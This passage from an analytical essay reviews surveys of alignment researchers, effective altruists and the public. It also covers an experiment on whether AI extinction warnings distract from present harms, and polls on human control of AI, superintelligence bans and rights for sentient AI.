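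Fewer researchers have surveyed the AI safety field itself. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for the technology company AE Studio. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. About 55% called themselves politically progressive and only four respondents called themselves conservative, so the field's alliances with conservatives don't reflect its researchers' politics. Respondents scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition. None of these results shows whether they want a posthuman future, because a person can want both that and a halt to AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does.

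AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though respondents had guessed that more than 40% would. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. The Rethink Priorities team objected in the comments that this was overstated, partly because AE Studio had asked how "promising" each cause was. People may call a small, new cause promising and still want most of the money to go elsewhere.

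Respondents in both of AE Studio's surveys also thought their community valued high intelligence about two and a half times as much as its members said they did. This is relevant to the charge that effective altruists rank people by IQ, because it suggests that members have noticed an elitist culture around them but don't share it, or don't admit that they do.

The newest poll is about concern for non-humans. In July, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and related sites to vote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. They work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI to care about all sentient beings. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 89% of those who voted on the question wanted developers to promote compassion in AI systems. Voters disagreed most about whether the AI safety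 community neglects non-human suffering. The 15 polls drew 1,444 votes, fewer than 100 each on average. CaML also questioned 14 researchers, but a commenter pointed out that about five of them worked mainly on animals or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that the panel was unusual.

None of these surveys reports answers to a direct question about replacing humanity, and critics have relied on personal estimates instead. Hendrycks quotes Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who guesses that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect machines to be morally better than humans, and about 5% because they expect machines to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks mentions no survey behind either figure, and both cover everyone who works on AI, including many people who have nothing to do with AI safety. Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the safety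 community supports handover, but her estimate is about who should govern, and someone could support handover and still expect humans to flourish.

Surveys of individuals may also miss how a community forms its members' opinions. Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), published in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. They examined online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these join several overlapping groups into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

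They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the community's forums in the evenings. Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave grants to many of its organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt that November, but the community carried on. The lead author went further in the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describing the field as a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency.

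Ahmed and colleagues give good reason not to treat every expert opinion from this community as independent evidence. But they describe how ideas spread and don't report how many members believe each one. They also chose not to study rival communities in depth. Researchers on AI bias, too, have their own conferences, funders and favourite texts. The Future Fund did invite some dissent in September 2022, when it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views about AI.

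Researchers could settle the question by asking safety researchers, their funders, staff at AI companies and a comparison group of other computer scientists about specific futures. In one, everyone freely chooses to become posthuman over several centuries. In another, happy AIs replace people against their will. Respondents would say whether each outcome was good, bad or neutral, and what risk of extinction they would accept to get it.

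Some people might hide an unpopular answer. Researchers could check for this with a list experiment. Half the respondents report how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and the other half do the same with those four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit it directly. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points, so the method could detect 30% agreement but couldn't distinguish Critch's 10% from zero.

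### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors complained in 2023 that FLI's pause letter ignored the damage AI was already doing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the broader charge that preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts society from discussing, studying and regulating problems such as discrimination, loss of privacy and labour rights violations.

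In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. Participants then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

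Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but it did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

The experiments are unlikely to have missed an effect because they were too small. Even with only 1,000 people in each group, they would probably have detected a drop in concern of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of psychology. The researchers also don't seem to have favoured the AI safety side. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes with annoyance that Hoes announced the results by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom". According to the University of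 Zurich, Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Reading a few headlines once, as participants did in the experiments, is very different from following the news for years. Participants could also become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of losing their jobs. But a foundation that spends $1 million on research into AI takeover can't spend it on tests for racial bias, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi measured neither money nor legislators' time, the scarce resources that critics have most reason to worry about.

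In a survey in the winter of 2023–24, about 600 effective altruists said they would give 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks and 18.7% to farmed animals. The share for AI was larger, and the share for global health smaller, than in an estimate of the movement's actual spending in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated early surveys of effective altruists, and that AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them.

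AI has therefore probably taken a larger share of effective altruists' attention, but mostly from malaria and poverty, since biased software was never one of their main causes. If extinction warnings have drawn money away from research on biased software, that money must have come mainly from governments, universities and other foundations, which these surveys don't cover.

The warnings might also attract attention that campaigners can then direct to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Their message tests supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which later endorsed the Declaration, so their advice may help explain why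 so much of it is about children, chatbots and legal liability. Present harms have become the main message for at least this part of the movement.

Legislators' behavior is harder to study, but political scientists have often sent randomly chosen lawmakers different messages to see how they respond. Researchers could brief some state legislators' offices on extinction, some on present harms and some on both, and give the rest no briefing. They could then count each office's bills, hearings and public statements on each subject for two years. If talk of extinction distracts legislators from present harms, offices briefed only on extinction would produce fewer bills on bias than offices that received no briefing. To study funding, researchers could check whether foundations' grants for work on present harms fell after they started to support AI safety, compared with grants from similar foundations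 that didn't.

### What the public thinks about human priority

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll on the Declaration's principles before releasing the document. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports the answers of 1,004 likely American voters, surveyed online on 19 and 20 February. Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrated power, protects children, relationships and privacy, and holds companies accountable. In the second, AI advances fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

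The first vision won by 80% to 10%. It had the support of 89% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who voted for Donald Trump. Narrower pairs gave similar results:

| Position that FLI favours | Support | Opposing position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | 77% | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 11% |
| Prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits | 69% | Concentration is natural, and policy shouldn't punish size | 16% |
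| Protect children and families from emotional dependence on AI | 73% | Let AI be a tutor, coach or companion without strict limits | 15% |
| Companies are legally responsible for harm | 72% | Punish only negligence and fraud, with light oversight | 15% |

Respondents also rated individual principles. The most popular in FLI's full summary, with 85% agreeing, was that people should have both the right and the practical means to steer and overrule AI systems. Sixty-nine percent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until the public strongly supports it and scientists agree that it can be developed safely and controllably; 9% disagreed, and the remaining 22% did neither.

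These margins are far too large to be accidents of sampling, so the poll establishes that most voters preferred the first vision. FLI gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin is wider because FLI weighted the answers, partly to match the 2024 electorate and partly to reduce the influence of people who failed attention checks, such as questions about politicians who don't exist. The weighted poll is about as precise as a random sample of 435 people.

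It is less clear which part of the first vision respondents preferred. A person who cared only about children's safety or only about monopolies had reason to choose it, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many would put humans first for its own sake. The second vision includes light regulation and trust in markets, and many people who dislike those would still welcome an AI doctor that works without supervision. A transhumanist who wants strict rules for AI companies and the freedom to upload her own mind would probably have picked the first vision too.

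The summary of the two visions doesn't mention the interests of animals and conscious machines, or the downsides control might have, such as a later cure for cancer. FLI's summary also gives no figure for the Declaration's clause on AI personhood. Support for the individual principles may be inflated because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. The poll is good evidence that voters reject fast, lightly regulated AI development, but it doesn't show how they would rank humans against other beings.

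The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people extend moral concern to new groups, surveyed 3,500 Americans in three nationally representative samples, one in 2021 and two in 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024). In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respectful treatment, and 38% supported legal rights for it. People showed more moral concern for AI than in 2021, but they also felt more threatened by it. Sixty-nine percent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

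If 71% of the public would respect a sentient AI and 69% would forbid anyone to build one, at least 40% must hold both opinions. Their position is close to the Declaration's rule that engineers shouldn't design systems that deserve personhood. A minority supported legal rights for sentient AI, but it was much larger than a reader of FLI's poll might expect.

The Sentience Institute's finding of support for banning AI smarter than humans also makes FLI's results more credible, because the institute has no stake in putting humans first. FLI got a similar figure in autumn 2025 from a survey of 2,000 adults that offered more than two options: about 64% wanted superhuman AI to wait until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or never to be built. But the Sentience Institute's figures date from 2023, when few people had used an AI agent, and opinions about AI rights may have changed a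 good deal since.

Surveys about altering humans offer transhumanists little support. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about brain implants that would let people process information far faster and more accurately. Widespread use would be a bad idea for society according to 56%, and a good one according to 13%. Opinion was evenly divided, at 30% each, on editing babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease. Most of the public would therefore probably not object to the word "altering" in the Declaration's preamble, though many would care whether the change cured a disease or enhanced a healthy person.

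Opinions about humanity's survival also depend heavily on what people have in mind when they answer. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 1,251 British people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Among those given no further details, only 23% thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one. The share rose to 77% when the researchers added that survivors would build a long-lasting and much better civilisation. The public seems to think first of the people who would die, as Torres does, but many people will agree with Bostrom once someone describes the future that would be lost.

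A better survey would make people choose between things they value. Researchers could ask each person to choose between pairs of possible futures that differ at random in who governs, how soon cures for major diseases arrive, how farm animals live, whether the AI systems have feelings and whether some people have become posthuman. With a dozen choices from each of several thousand people, they could estimate how many extra years people would wait for cures to keep humans in charge, and whether that number falls when the AI systems have feelings. They could also vary who the "humans" in charge are, to see whether respondents would still count an enhanced person or a digital copy of someone who had died as human.
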